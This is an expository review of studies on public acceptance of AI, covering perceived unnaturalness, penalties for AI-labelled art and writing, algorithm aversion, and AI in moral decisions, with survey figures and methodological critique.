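A score of 100% would mean perfect predictions, and 0% would mean predictions no better than always guessing the overall average. Predictions based on all five qualities scored 91.4%, and those based on risk and benefit alone scored 69.6%. Dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability together added the other 21.8 points, so unnaturalness by itself added less than that.

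The 91.4% also describes average ratings, which don't show how much people disagreed. Differences between uses accounted for only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings, so the average qualities of a use explain about a third of that variation (0.914 × 0.367). Much of the rest depends on who is answering.

### How much unnaturalness matters

The weights alone can mislead because some qualities vary more between uses than others. The next table multiplies each weight by the gap between the uses where the most and the fewest people ticked that quality. The result is how far each quality could move a rating within the range the survey covered.

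| Quality | Organizational uses | Personal uses |
|---|---|---|
| Unnaturalness | −1.76 | −1.45 |
| Risk | −1.38 | −0.84 |
| Dishonesty | −0.89 | −0.97 |
| Benefit | +0.83 | +2.12 |
| Reduced accountability | −0.50 | −0.09 |

Perceived unnaturalness has the largest effect on acceptance of organizational uses of AI and the second largest, after benefit, on acceptance of personal uses. The effect of benefit on acceptance of organizational uses is small enough to be due to chance, as is the effect of accountability on acceptance of personal uses.

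People saw similar risks and benefits in two organizational uses, AI drug discovery and a robot that gives classroom lectures. For drug discovery, 42% saw a risk and 57% a benefit, compared with 37% and 53% for the robot lecturer. But only 14% called drug discovery unnatural, while 58% said this of the robot lecturer. Average acceptability was 4.89 for drug discovery and 3.72 for the lecturer. According to the formula, unnaturalness accounts for 1.15 points of this gap. However, a robot lecturer also replaces a teacher whom pupils may know and like, and none of the five descriptions covers that loss.

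### A German survey without naturalness

The results of Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, seem to leave little for perceived unnaturalness to explain. They asked 1,100 Germans about 71 statements on what AI might do within ten years, such as "AI administers justice in legal matters". Each person rated 15 statements on six-point scales that included risk, usefulness and whether the development was positive or negative overall. Perceived risk and benefit explained 96.4% of the variation in overall value between statements, and benefit had the larger influence.

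This figure is high partly because "useful" and "positive" mean nearly the same thing to someone answering quickly. The two ratings correlated at 0.90, so usefulness alone could account for about 82% of the variation in value. Brauner and colleagues accept that their method captures quick, heuristic reactions rather than careful assessments.

Some answers make little sense as literal judgments of usefulness. On a scale from −100 to +100, participants rated the usefulness of "AI creates valuable works of art that are traded for money" at −38, below "AI destroys humanity" at −29. They also rated AI art as one of the safest developments on the list, so fear cannot explain the low score. They may have been expressing a general dislike of AI art, which could include a feeling that art ought to come from people.

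They also rated "AI helps us to have better relationships" as useless (−34) and negative (−32), although the statement describes a good result. They thought this statement the least likely to come true, so many may have been rating what they expected AI to do to relationships rather than the result described. The same problem arises in the drug experiments with people who doubted the safety figures.

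Brauner and colleagues did not ask about naturalness, so their survey cannot show that it is irrelevant. If people rate unnatural things as less useful because they dislike them, as the affect heuristic predicts, some of the influence of unnaturalness will appear as lower perceived benefit.

Eriksson and colleagues suggest that risk and benefit explained less in their own survey because it asked about human decisions to use AI, which people judge by more than the outcomes of those decisions. The question format could also have contributed, because a six-point scale records small differences in risk and benefit that a tick box misses. With finer scales, risk and benefit might have explained more than 69.6% of the variation in the American survey, leaving less for unnaturalness to explain.

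### Whether unnaturalness is standing in for something else

Across the 100 uses, unnaturalness correlated with benefit at −0.62, the strongest correlation between any two of the five qualities. The correlations averaged 0.26 in absolute value. Regression can separate two qualities this strongly correlated, but only if the survey measures both well.

The survey measured benefit poorly. Participants ticked whether a use "creates benefit to someone", which even a harmful use can do. For example, 45% ticked it for a company that deliberately gives an AI system false training data to bias its results. The question didn't measure how large the benefits were or who got them. If uses that people call unnatural also tend to have smaller benefits, some of the effect of unnaturalness in the formula may be due to those smaller benefits.

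The share of participants who ticked "risky" doesn't show how severe they thought the risk was. The same share (94%) ticked it for AI that launches nuclear weapons and for an AI-driven car with nobody on board, yet they rated the car much more acceptable (3.43 against 1.31). Fewer participants found the car unnatural (28% against 62%), but the obvious difference is that a nuclear war could kill millions of people.

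People may also use "unnatural" to mean something more specific, for example that AI lacks the mind a role requires. Dong and Conway report a survey of 10,000 people in 20 countries about AI in six occupations, including judges, care workers and religious workers. Fear of AI in these jobs depended on how closely the traits people thought a job needed matched those they thought AI could have. Similarly, someone who calls an AI romance unnatural may mean that AI cannot love anyone back. This is a belief about what the relationship would be like, so it could be an instrumental reason for preferring a human partner.

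The regression's weight on unnaturalness is not an estimate of *w*, the weight on naturalness itself, because unmeasured differences of this kind count as outcomes in the first section's sum. Isolating *w* would require a matched-outcome test, which the survey did not include.

### Whether "unnatural" just means "bad"

Disapproval could also lead people to call a use of AI unnatural. They may decide that the use is wrong and then tick "unnatural" because it sounds like a criticism. Those who had moralized AI might do this for almost every use. Survey participants ticked the qualities before they rated acceptability, but they could easily have formed an opinion of each use as soon as they read about it.

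Eriksson and colleagues tested this by separating people who found a use acceptable from those who found it unacceptable. They calculated how often each group ticked each quality, then averaged the two rates with equal weight.

A made-up example shows the effect of weighting opponents and supporters equally. Suppose that "unnatural" is only a word of disapproval, which 80% of opponents and 20% of supporters tick whatever the use. If 90% of people oppose one use and 10% oppose another, the ordinary unnaturalness scores will be 74% and 26%, and they differ only because the first use has more opponents. With equal weights, both uses score 50%, and unnaturalness no longer predicts acceptance.

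With these neutralized scores, the five qualities explained 46.6% of the variation in acceptability, about half as much as before. If the words had only expressed approval or disapproval, as in the example, the figure should have been close to zero.

The true contribution of the qualities could be higher than 46.6%. Few people found it acceptable to let AI launch nuclear weapons, so the supporters' scores for that use must come from a handful of answers, which makes them unreliable and the predictions worse. If people reject some uses because they seem unnatural, the adjustment also removes part of that effect.

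But the adjustment does not remove all the influence of disapproval, although Eriksson and colleagues think it does. Opponents include everyone who gave one of the three lowest ratings. People who find a use completely unacceptable may tick more criticisms than those who find it slightly unacceptable, and the most unpopular uses have more of these strong opponents. The neutralized scores for those uses could therefore still be too high.

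The 46.6% figure also covers all five qualities together. The clearest evidence about unnaturalness alone is that supporters and opponents partly agreed about which uses were unnatural. Across the uses, the two groups' unnaturalness scores correlated at 0.55, compared with a slightly higher 0.69 for risk and only 0.20 for benefit. People's answers about benefit therefore seem to depend much more on whether they approve of a use than their answers about unnaturalness do.

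### Unnatural but acceptable

People do not always object to uses of AI that they call unnatural, especially when the question is how to treat an AI system.

| Item | Unnatural | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| A business requires staff to be courteous to AI systems | 65% | 4.45 |
| A person deletes an AI companion that says it has feelings and asks not to be "killed" | 54% | 4.75 |
| A person apologizes to an AI system for confusing instructions | 46% | 5.25 |
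| A person uses AI to choose a thesis topic | 13% | 2.99 |
| An organization exploits an AI system's trust to extract information | 21% | 2.22 |

More people called compulsory courtesy unnatural than called AI that launches nuclear weapons unnatural, but on average respondents found compulsory courtesy slightly acceptable. They found exploiting an AI system's trust much less acceptable, though few of them called it unnatural. These answers would be hard to explain if "unnatural" meant only "bad".

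Participants may have taken "unnatural" to mean "strange" here. An order to be polite to software is odd but not immoral. In the companion case, they may have ticked "unnatural" because a machine was begging for its life, not because they thought deleting it was unnatural. The survey did not define the word or ask participants what they meant by it.

The formula for the treatment of AI gives unnaturalness a weight of −2.74, which lowers the predicted rating for deleting the companion by about 1.5 points. The resulting prediction of 4.20 is too low. The error is larger for an organization that shuts down an AI system which claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing, where the prediction is 4.26 and the actual rating is 5.24. For someone who constantly insults a voice assistant, the prediction of 3.86 is too high, since the actual rating is 2.82.

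In the version published in 2026, Eriksson and colleagues argue that people accept ending an AI system as a legitimate exercise of human control. That could explain why the formula underestimates the acceptability of deletion and shutdown, since none of its five qualities concerns who has the right to decide. People may find insults unacceptable because they think insults reveal an unpleasant character, which the five qualities also don't cover.

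### Experience and perceived unnaturalness

People with more experience of a use tended to consider it less unnatural, less risky, less dishonest, more beneficial and more acceptable. The typical correlation between experience and acceptability was 0.34 for personal uses, 0.21 for organizational uses and 0.22 for the treatment of AI.

Eriksson and colleagues estimated that the five qualities accounted for about 44% of the link between experience and acceptability. In the published version, they describe personal experience as "a key psychological mechanism for attitude change". But they surveyed each person only once, so they did not observe anyone's attitude changing.

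People choose many of their experiences. Someone who thinks a romance with a chatbot is unnatural will probably not start one, so most people who have tried it will be those who never minded. General scepticism about technology could also lead people both to avoid AI and to call it unnatural. In a survey of 3,524 American adults, *What governs attitudes towards AI* found that this scepticism was an important influence on attitudes to AI.

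Eriksson and colleagues point out that people often have no choice about the AI that organizations use, yet those with more experience of these uses also tended to accept them more. This is a reasonable reply, but the link was weaker for organizational uses than for personal ones, as one would expect if choice explained part of it. People who like technology may also notice it more often at work.

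The measure of experience has further problems. For personal uses, one of its two statements was "Most people in my country do this". A person can agree with that without ever having tried the use, and believing that a use is common is close to believing that it is normal. Participants also reported hardly any experience with the uses that seemed most unnatural. Romance with a robot averaged 1.05 on a scale that started at 1.

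Random assignment avoids the problem that people choose whether to use chatbots. In April 2023, when many people had never used one, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned some of their 220 participants to have a short conversation with a chatbot. The title of their paper, *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, indicates that the conversation did not change how people felt about AI in general. Years of regular use might have a larger effect.

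The kind of experience people have in mind may also matter. In *Recalled AI Experiences Shift Evaluations of AI but Not of Humans*, Dan and Hoshino asked some participants to describe satisfying experiences with AI and found that recalling experiences changed how people evaluated AI. Frequent contact with a poor customer service bot could presumably make people like AI less.

Acceptance can also fall while a technology spreads. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared two representative surveys of about 1,500 Swiss residents each, conducted before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The public had become less willing to accept AI, although many more people had presumably used it by then. Alarming news or bad experiences could have outweighed any benefit of familiarity. The result weakens the assumption that exposure removes objections, though it does not show that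 exposure causes them.

### The missing experiment

By late 2026, there seemed to be no independent replication of the American survey, and no experiment that changed how natural a use of AI appears while keeping its risks and benefits the same. The nearest experiments changed something else:

- *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) gave a chatbot that helped people to spot fraudulent emails a personality with high, medium or low artificiality. It measured the users' experience of the chatbot, which is different from whether they think such a use should be allowed.
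- *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) had 815 Americans read about AI, in some cases in language that described it as if it were human. Humanlike language may make AI seem more natural to some people and more unsettling to others.
- *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) varied whether an AI assistant was autonomous or sentient, and measured how threatened people felt and whether they supported bans. An autonomous assistant may also seem more dangerous, so its effects would not isolate unnaturalness.

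Hingston's experiment with cereal in different supermarket aisles suggests a better design. Researchers could describe the same care robot to everyone, with the same safety record, but present it to half of them as a household appliance and to the other half as a carer. If people found the appliance less unnatural and more acceptable, but just as risky and useful, unnaturalness would be a likely cause of the difference in acceptance.

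Such an experiment would be worth repeating in several countries, since people elsewhere may weigh unnaturalness quite differently than Americans appear to. *Who lets AI take over?* (2026) found that countries differed by nearly 30 percentage points in people's willingness to give socially important roles to AI, even after adjusting for individual characteristics and attitudes.

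## Art and writing labelled as made by AI

With art and writing, researchers can test attitudes to AI without changing the work at all. They show everyone the same picture, tune or text, say in some cases that a human made it and in others that AI did, and compare the ratings. The AI label effect is the change in ratings when people hear that AI made the work:

AI label effect = average rating with the AI label − average rating with the human label.

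When people rate the same work under different labels, its quality cannot explain a difference in their ratings. Döring and Mohseni (2025), in *Anti-AI Bias Toward Couple Images and Couple Counseling*, explain that other methods lack this advantage. Someone who tells a survey that AI images are poor, or who prefers a photograph to an AI image, may be reacting to real flaws in the images.

Studies that label art and writing as made by AI are the closest AI research comes to the matched-outcome tests with natural products. They are better in one way, because people can see a whole picture for themselves but often doubt that two drugs are equally safe. People can also express no preference by giving equal ratings. However, a label changes several beliefs at once, such as how much effort went into the work, what its maker meant by it and who earns money from it, so a lower rating for AI is not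 enough to show that naturalness matters.

### How large the penalty is

In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) showed 149 people 30 AI-made paintings, each randomly labelled "human-created" or "AI-created". People rated the paintings lower when they were labelled "AI-created", by 0.17 standard deviations for liking, 0.22 for beauty, 0.47 for profundity and 0.61 for monetary value.

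Döring and Mohseni extended the method to intimate subjects with a national sample of 2,658 German adults. Participants judged romantic but not sexually explicit images of couples, and excerpts from couple counselling about sexuality. The table compares the results with those of Abel and Johnson's *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (2025) and of three experiments that Döring and Mohseni reviewed.

| What people judged | Penalty for the AI label (standard deviations) |
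|---|---|
| Liking for impressionist-style paintings | 0.06 |
| Liking for paintings (Bellaiche and colleagues) | 0.17 |
| Romantic images of couples | 0.21 |
| Excerpts from couple counselling | 0.23 |
| Quality of a short story | 0.28 |
| Sexual arousal from pictures of models in swimwear or underwear | 0.43 |
| Liking for classical piano performances | 0.68 |

The images of couples and models are a special case because the human label described them as photographs. That label implies that the people shown are real, which may not be true of an AI image. Viewers could care about that difference without caring who or what produced the image.

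Döring and Mohseni found 15 articles that used the label method, covering 27 experiments. Eleven articles reported a penalty for AI, two found no consistent effect and two found an advantage. Both articles that found an advantage were about news on divisive subjects, such as abortion and the Paris climate accord, where readers may expect a machine to be more neutral than a reporter. A simple preference for the natural would not predict this advantage.

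For visual art, Alwin de Rooij combined the results of many experiments in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025). The average penalty depended on what people were judging:

| Type of judgment | Studies | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Visual features, such as colour and shape | 6 | Small |
| Feelings and value, such as liking, beauty and awe | 27 | Small |
| Meaning, creativity and skill | 26 | Moderate |

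The results varied so much between studies that de Rooij doubts the penalty is a fixed feature of how people respond to AI art. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, reports that the penalty was weaker among younger people, and in laboratories and galleries than online. De Rooij also told Dolan that many experiments present AI as an artist working alone, although artists mostly use it as a material. The penalty could therefore be smaller for the art people encounter outside experiments.

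### Attempts to remove the penalty

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments, which tested creative writing. There were 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, conducted between March 2023 and June 2024. According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, labelling writing as AI-made lowered its ratings by an average of 6.2%, enough to take a story from 5 points to about 4.7. Most of the experiments described the supposed human author only as "a participant in a prior study", so a preference for famous writers does not explain the lower ratings there.

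The researchers tried several ways to reduce the penalty, and none worked reliably:

- Changing the text: they varied whether it was poetry or prose, whether the narrator spoke in the first person, and whether the characters were humans, animals, aliens or robots.
- Changing the standard: they asked some readers to judge objective quality and coherence instead of artistry.
- Praising AI: they had some participants first read about its impressive emotional or cognitive abilities.
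- Humanizing AI: they gave it a name, a gender and a picture. This made the penalty larger in one experiment, but not in two attempts to repeat the result.
- Adding a person: they told some readers that a human had written the text with AI's help.

A human name and face did not consistently reduce or increase the penalty. They should have reduced it if people dislike AI writing for being far from nature, and might have increased it if people think that authors ought to be human.

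One experiment tested for contagion, the idea that even a trace of something foreign spoils the whole. In it, 1,572 people read prize-winning stories by human authors. Saying that AI had written a story lowered its appeal by 0.393 points, and saying that a person had written it using AI lowered it by 0.390. Contagion predicts roughly this result, but the researchers did not tell readers how much the AI had contributed, and readers may have assumed that it wrote most of the story.

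### What people will give up for human writing

Lower ratings do not always lead people to act differently. Abel and Johnson asked 654 Americans to read the first half of a short story by the language model GPT-4. They led half to believe that the author Jason Brown had written it, and told the other half that ChatGPT had. Participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend typing out text to read it. The researchers used a random price to decide who got the ending, so it was in participants' interest to answer honestly.

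The AI label lowered ratings of the story, but not the amount of money people offered. The average offer was about 18 cents, and the two groups differed by only 0.2 cents. About 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but the label did not significantly change their offers either. The experiment could have missed a small effect, though probably not one larger than 0.18 standard deviations. Raj and colleagues also found no significant effect in an experiment that let people give up 10 cents to read another piece.

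Readers in the middle of a story may want to know how it ends regardless of who wrote it. They might care more about who made a work when choosing a book to start or a picture to hang. The preferences people show may also depend on how they compare works. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) found that asking people to choose between two works could reveal a preference for human art that separate ratings may miss. Likewise, people prefer natural drugs more strongly when they compare two drugs side by side.

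### Effort

People often treat effort as a sign of quality. If they rate AI art lower because it seems effortless, they should think better of an AI system that works harder. A preference for the natural does not predict this, and might predict the opposite, since extra processing makes food seem less natural.

In *Will people embrace AI art?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 60 Chinese students to rate AI-made paintings. The researchers attributed the paintings to human artists, an ordinary AI system or "SuperPainter", a system that had supposedly taken four years to develop and needed 30 to 40 minutes for each picture. The students rated paintings attributed to human artists highest. They considered those attributed to SuperPainter more creative, beautiful and delicate than those attributed to the ordinary system, but did not like them significantly more.

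This supports the effort explanation, but the description also made SuperPainter sound like a better model. Students may have been responding to its expected quality instead of its effort.

In three of Raj and colleagues' experiments, differences in perceived effort statistically accounted for the whole penalty, but in at least two of them, so did differences in perceived authenticity and emotion. People who dislike the idea of AI writing may give it low marks on every question, so this kind of analysis cannot show which belief came first.

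### Authenticity and communication

People also use art to communicate with each other. A reader who is moved by a poem about grief may feel cheated to learn that nobody felt that grief. If this explains the penalty, the AI label should lower ratings of a work's meaning more than ratings of its appearance, and it should have no effect when people don't expect a personal message. A general dislike of artificial things gives no reason to expect either pattern.

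The results of Bellaiche and colleagues and of de Rooij both fit the first prediction. Evidence on the second comes from Zhang and colleagues, who asked 102 students to rate practical ideas, such as making belts from a flexible resin. Ratings did not differ significantly between ideas labelled as AI's and ideas labelled as human, although the evidence for no difference was only weak to moderate. The result also fits a narrower kind of naturalness bias, in which people mind artificiality only in things they think ought to be natural or human.

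The writing experiments give less support to the idea that people rate work labelled as AI-made lower because it lacks an author's own experience. The penalty for the label was not consistently larger for first-person stories or for judgments of artistry, where that experience should matter more.

Still, perceived authenticity accounted for the penalty in every experiment by Raj and colleagues that measured authenticity. But "authentic" can mean "sincere" or "genuine, not artificial", and the second meaning is close to "natural". Perceived authenticity may therefore be partly perceived naturalness. Researchers could check this by also asking participants how unnatural the writing seems.

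### Threat to human uniqueness

*Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) argues that AI art threatens the belief that creativity sets humans apart, and that people protect this belief by undervaluing the art. If so, the penalty for an AI label should be concentrated among people who hold the belief, and should grow when AI seems more threatening, even if it seems no less natural.

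In their four experiments, a total of 1,708 participants compared two works, one labelled as human-made and the other as AI-made. *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (Hedrih, 2023) reports that in the third experiment, the AI label reduced awe only among people who strongly believed that creativity is uniquely human. In the fourth and largest experiment, the penalty also appeared among other people, but it was stronger among those with this belief. The belief seems to increase the penalty but may not be necessary for it.

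These results do not show that people feel threatened by AI, because someone who thinks only humans can create has a reason to call an AI picture uncreative whether or not AI worries them. Raj and colleagues measured threats to identity in two experiments and found that such threats did not account for the penalty.

### Artists' income and copied work

People may also object to how companies build AI systems or to what happens to artists. In that case, the penalty should shrink if artists agree to the use of their work, are paid for it and keep their jobs, even though these changes would not make AI art any more natural.

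Zhang and colleagues had 120 students choose between paintings labelled as the work of a company's artists and paintings labelled as the work of AI. Some students read that AI would lighten the artists' workload, and others read that the company might cut artists' jobs if the AI did well. The students who read about job cuts chose the AI paintings less often. The researchers interpret this as a response to the threat from AI, but sympathy for the artists would explain it equally well. Job losses cannot fully explain the preference for paintings with the human label, because the students who read about lighter workloads also preferred them.

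Abel and Johnson asked people who said they would pay more for human writing why they would do so. About 81% said human writing was more meaningful, 64% cared about writers' livelihoods and 33% had ethical or environmental concerns about AI. Participants could pick these reasons from a list, which may have made some reasons seem more important than they were.

There is less evidence about copying. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) reviews earlier research in which artists feared that companies had used their work to train AI without their consent. One artist interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) thought that asking permission would make AI "a lot more ethical", but still worried about what people would make with it. Artists have more at stake than most viewers, so their views may not explain the public's ratings.

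In an experiment that Döring and Mohseni reviewed, people judged AI images in the style of the painter Joaquín Sorolla more harshly after learning how generative AI works. They may have objected to copying, or the explanation may have made the images seem more mechanical. To test these possibilities more clearly, researchers could describe the same AI picture to everyone but tell half of them that the system was trained only on work by artists who had agreed and been paid.

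### A test of naturalness

Effort and authenticity are the best-supported explanations, but naturalness could still contribute. A study could test this by showing people the same abstract pattern with one of three labels: painted by a person, generated by AI or formed by frost on a window. Frost is natural, but its patterns involve no effort or intent to communicate. If people value naturalness, they should rate the frost pattern above the AI one. If they only object to the lack of a human maker, they should rate both equally low.

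### Whether a lower rating is a mistake

Bellaiche and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Newman and Bloom in which people preferred artworks labelled as originals to identical works labelled as forgeries. Few would call this an error, because an original has a connection to the artist that even a perfect copy lacks. People may value human art over AI art for the same reason. If so, the AI label effect is a bias only in the sense that the work's visible qualities don't explain it.

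An openly labelled AI picture is more like a machine-made product than a forgery, because a forger deceives people. Abel and Johnson note that people pay more for handmade goods even when machine-made versions work just as well.

Whether a lower rating is a mistake also depends on the question. If people are asked what a painting is worth, who made it is relevant, since buyers often pay for the artist's name. But students in Zhang and colleagues' study also rated paintings as less delicate when they were labelled as made by AI, and Abel and Johnson's readers found the same story more predictable with that label. These judgments do look like mistakes, because a label cannot change how delicate a painting is or how predictable a story's sentences are.

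Counselling falls in between. The same advice should be equally sound whoever gives it, but some clients may also want to feel that another person understands them.

### Rules that require AI labels

People often cannot tell whether a human or AI made a work, so a label can give them information they care about. In *Perceived Creativity and Evaluation Bias Toward Generative AI Artworks among University Students* (Xiong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), Chinese students guessed whether humans or AI had made poems and oil paintings. They were right about 55% of the time for poems and 41% for paintings, while random guessing would give 50%.

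Their mistakes may also follow a pattern. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people who love an AI picture tend to think a human made it. If so, unlabelled AI art will most often mislead people about the works they like best. (The study did not vary how much people liked the pictures, so believing that a human made a picture may instead be what makes people love it.)

Bellaiche argues that audiences deserve to know who made a work (Dolan, 2023, *New psychology research reveals why people prefer human-created artwork to AI-created artwork*). The University of Michigan article, which notes that the US Congress is considering disclosure legislation, warns that compulsory labels could prejudice audiences against a work. The same label may help a reader who values human authorship and lead another to underrate the prose.

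Readers penalized AI assistance about as much as full AI authorship, so under a single "made with AI" label, a novelist who used AI to tidy a few paragraphs could face the same penalty as someone who generated a whole book. A labelling rule could exempt minor uses or require a description of what the AI did. Researchers would need to test whether readers respond to such descriptions.

Labels also give creators a reason to hide their use of AI. Audiences are poor at detecting it, so honest authors could be at a disadvantage unless regulators have some other way to check. Abel and Johnson's experiment suggests that labels might lower ratings without reducing sales, which would weaken the incentive to hide AI use. They report that online retailers have begun to require labels on AI-generated books, but that nobody has yet studied the effect on sales.

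If readers expect a machine to be neutral, an AI label on a political article could make them trust it more, even if the article is wrong. Lawmakers who want to use labels to protect people from false news should therefore test them on news, because they may not work as they do on paintings and poems.

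## Decisions made by AI instead of people

The quality of a medical or parole decision usually matters more than who made it, whereas a buyer may reasonably care who painted a picture. Some people still want a human to decide when an algorithm would do as well or better, a preference psychologists call algorithm aversion. Naturalness bias is only one possible cause. To narrow down the causes, researchers compare how people judge a human and an AI system that make the same decision or have equal records of success.

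### Losing confidence after a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people could earn money for accurate forecasts. In three, participants used application data to predict how well past business students had done. In the other two, they predicted how American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on a person's forecasts, usually their own, or on those of a statistical model far simpler than modern AI.

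The model was always the better choice, as people's average errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's for the students and 90% to 97% larger for the airline passengers. But participants who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. In three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, this was true even of participants who had seen the model beat the human.

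In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged about 3.1 on a five-point scale among people who had not seen its forecasts and about 2.6 among those who had. Seeing a person make larger errors than the model reliably reduced confidence in that person in only one of four experiments.

Naturalness cannot explain this loss of confidence, because the model was equally artificial before and after participants saw its mistakes. People who had not seen the mistakes were more confident in the model than in the human. In the sum from the first section, seeing the mistakes lowered *E*, the expected value of the outcomes, but gave people no reason to change *w*, the weight on naturalness itself.

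Another result is easier to reconcile with *w*. Most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human. Since their confidence was equal, something else must have decided the choice, possibly a liking for human judgment. However, many of these participants were choosing their own forecasts and may have wanted to rely on themselves. People seemed more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts.

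### Moral decisions with known outcomes

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) examines decisions about life, death and freedom. Participants read about either a human or a machine and rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that human or machine to make the decision.

| Decision | Outcome | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | Not stated | 4.33 | 2.80 |
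| Parole | Not stated | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Drone strike on a terrorist | Target survives, four children die | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Risky surgery on a child | Child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery on a child | Child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

When the outcome was not stated, participants could assume that a machine would decide badly. This was harder to assume in the last case, where the doctor and the machine both chose to operate and the child regained control of his body. The machine's rating was still 0.72 points lower than the doctor's. But a good result can be luck, and participants may have thought that the machine took a bigger risk.

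Bigman and Gray told 201 people the success rates of a doctor and a machine, then asked which should make a decision about surgery. When both had a success rate of 75%, only 7% of participants chose the machine. This rose to 72% when the machine's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%.

The share choosing the human doctor fell from 93% when the human and the AI were equally accurate to 28% when the human's decisions went wrong five times as often. The share choosing natural drugs fell by a similar amount when those drugs were worse. Most people who prefer a human at equal accuracy would apparently give up that preference for a large enough gain in accuracy. The 28% who still chose the human either accepted the higher error rate or doubted the figures. Participants had to pick one of the two, so the 93% probably includes people with only a slight preference.

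Better performance had much less influence when people did not have to choose between a doctor and a machine. In a separate experiment, each participant rated only one of them, after reading that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. Raising the success rate from 75% to 95% made no significant difference to how acceptable participants found the decision-maker. Publishing an AI system's accuracy may therefore do little to increase its acceptance unless people are choosing directly between it and a less accurate human.

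The reversal also appears in other researchers' data. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed experiments on medical care by Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge. People preferred a human provider to an AI when both had performed equally well, but clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had performed better.

### When people prefer AI

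For some tasks, people favour the algorithm without any evidence that it is better. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports several experiments in which people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included estimating numbers from an image and forecasting the popularity of songs.

The preference for algorithmic advice weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, which fits the results of Dietvorst and colleagues. Logg and colleagues also report that professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

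In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 163 studies and 82,078 participants, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to reconcile the conflicting results. They propose that people prefer AI when they both think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need to tailor the decision to an individual. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held, and preferred humans by 0.50 otherwise.

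MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of a task for which people tend to favour AI. They resist it more in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis, where they think a human will better recognize their circumstances.

The figure of 0.50 includes tasks at which people think AI is worse. Part of the preference for humans therefore reflects expected performance, so the figure does not measure naturalness bias. The reversal is more informative because it shows that other considerations outweigh any general preference for humans in many impersonal tasks.

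Two other meta-analyses find a smaller average preference for humans. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) estimate a preference of 0.21 standard deviations across 440 results, but argue that it depends strongly on context and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combines 287 results from more than 119,000 people and finds a small reluctance to accept AI that has decreased over time. AI became both more capable and more familiar over that period, and either change could explain the decrease.

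The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes another meta-analysis, which found that people generally preferred human advice to AI advice when deciding whether to follow it. There was no significant difference when they only evaluated the content. The preference for human advice was also weaker when the matter had little personal relevance.

One might expect people to care more about accuracy when a decision is important, and so to use the better algorithm more. In the experiment reported in *When it really matters*, they used it less. To see why this is a problem for a simple naturalness explanation, let *k* be the importance of the decision. A person should choose the algorithm when

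*k* × (*E* of the algorithm's decision − *E* of the human's decision) > *w*.

If the algorithm is better, raising *k* increases the left-hand side, so a fixed *w* should matter less as the stakes rise. The opposite result means that either *w* also rises with the stakes or people do not fully believe the algorithm is better. They may worry, for example, that it will fail badly in the one case that matters to them.

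### Applying moral rules and deciding what they should be

People can find the same AI system more acceptable in one moral role than another. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) told 302 Americans about a clothing company that wanted to avoid forced labour. They told half that the company had adopted outside rules and needed someone to apply them, and the other half that it had no rules yet and needed someone to decide what they should be.

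Participants used a slider to show whether they thought a person called Everett or an AI system called Evalu8 would produce more ethical outcomes, from 0 (completely favouring the human) to 100 (completely favouring the AI). The average was 46.9 for applying rules and 34.5 for deciding on them, a difference of 0.34 standard deviations. The first average is close enough to the midpoint of 50 to be consistent with no overall preference, but the second shows a clear preference for the human.

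In their own explanations, about 35% of participants who read about AI applying rules mentioned that AI has no selfish motives, compared with 18% of those who read about AI deciding on rules. About 52% of the participants who read about deciding on rules mentioned that moral situations need a human, for instance because they involve emotion, compared with 33% of those who read about applying them.

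In four other experiments, participants read about a human or an AI enforcing a company's ethical rules, and they viewed the company more favourably when it used AI. The gap was largest for a bank, which scored 5.24 with AI and 4.21 with a human on a seven-point scale. But these scenarios mentioned the company's financial incentives to behave badly, such as executives' bonuses, which gave participants a reason to suspect the human.

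Nyilasy and colleagues tested whether suspicion explains AI's advantage by telling some participants that the human or AI had previously put profit before ethics. This made people much less willing to buy from the company, but AI kept an advantage of about 0.3 points, the same as without the information. Participants still suspected the human of selfishness more than they suspected the AI, so the experiment cannot show whether suspicion explains the advantage.

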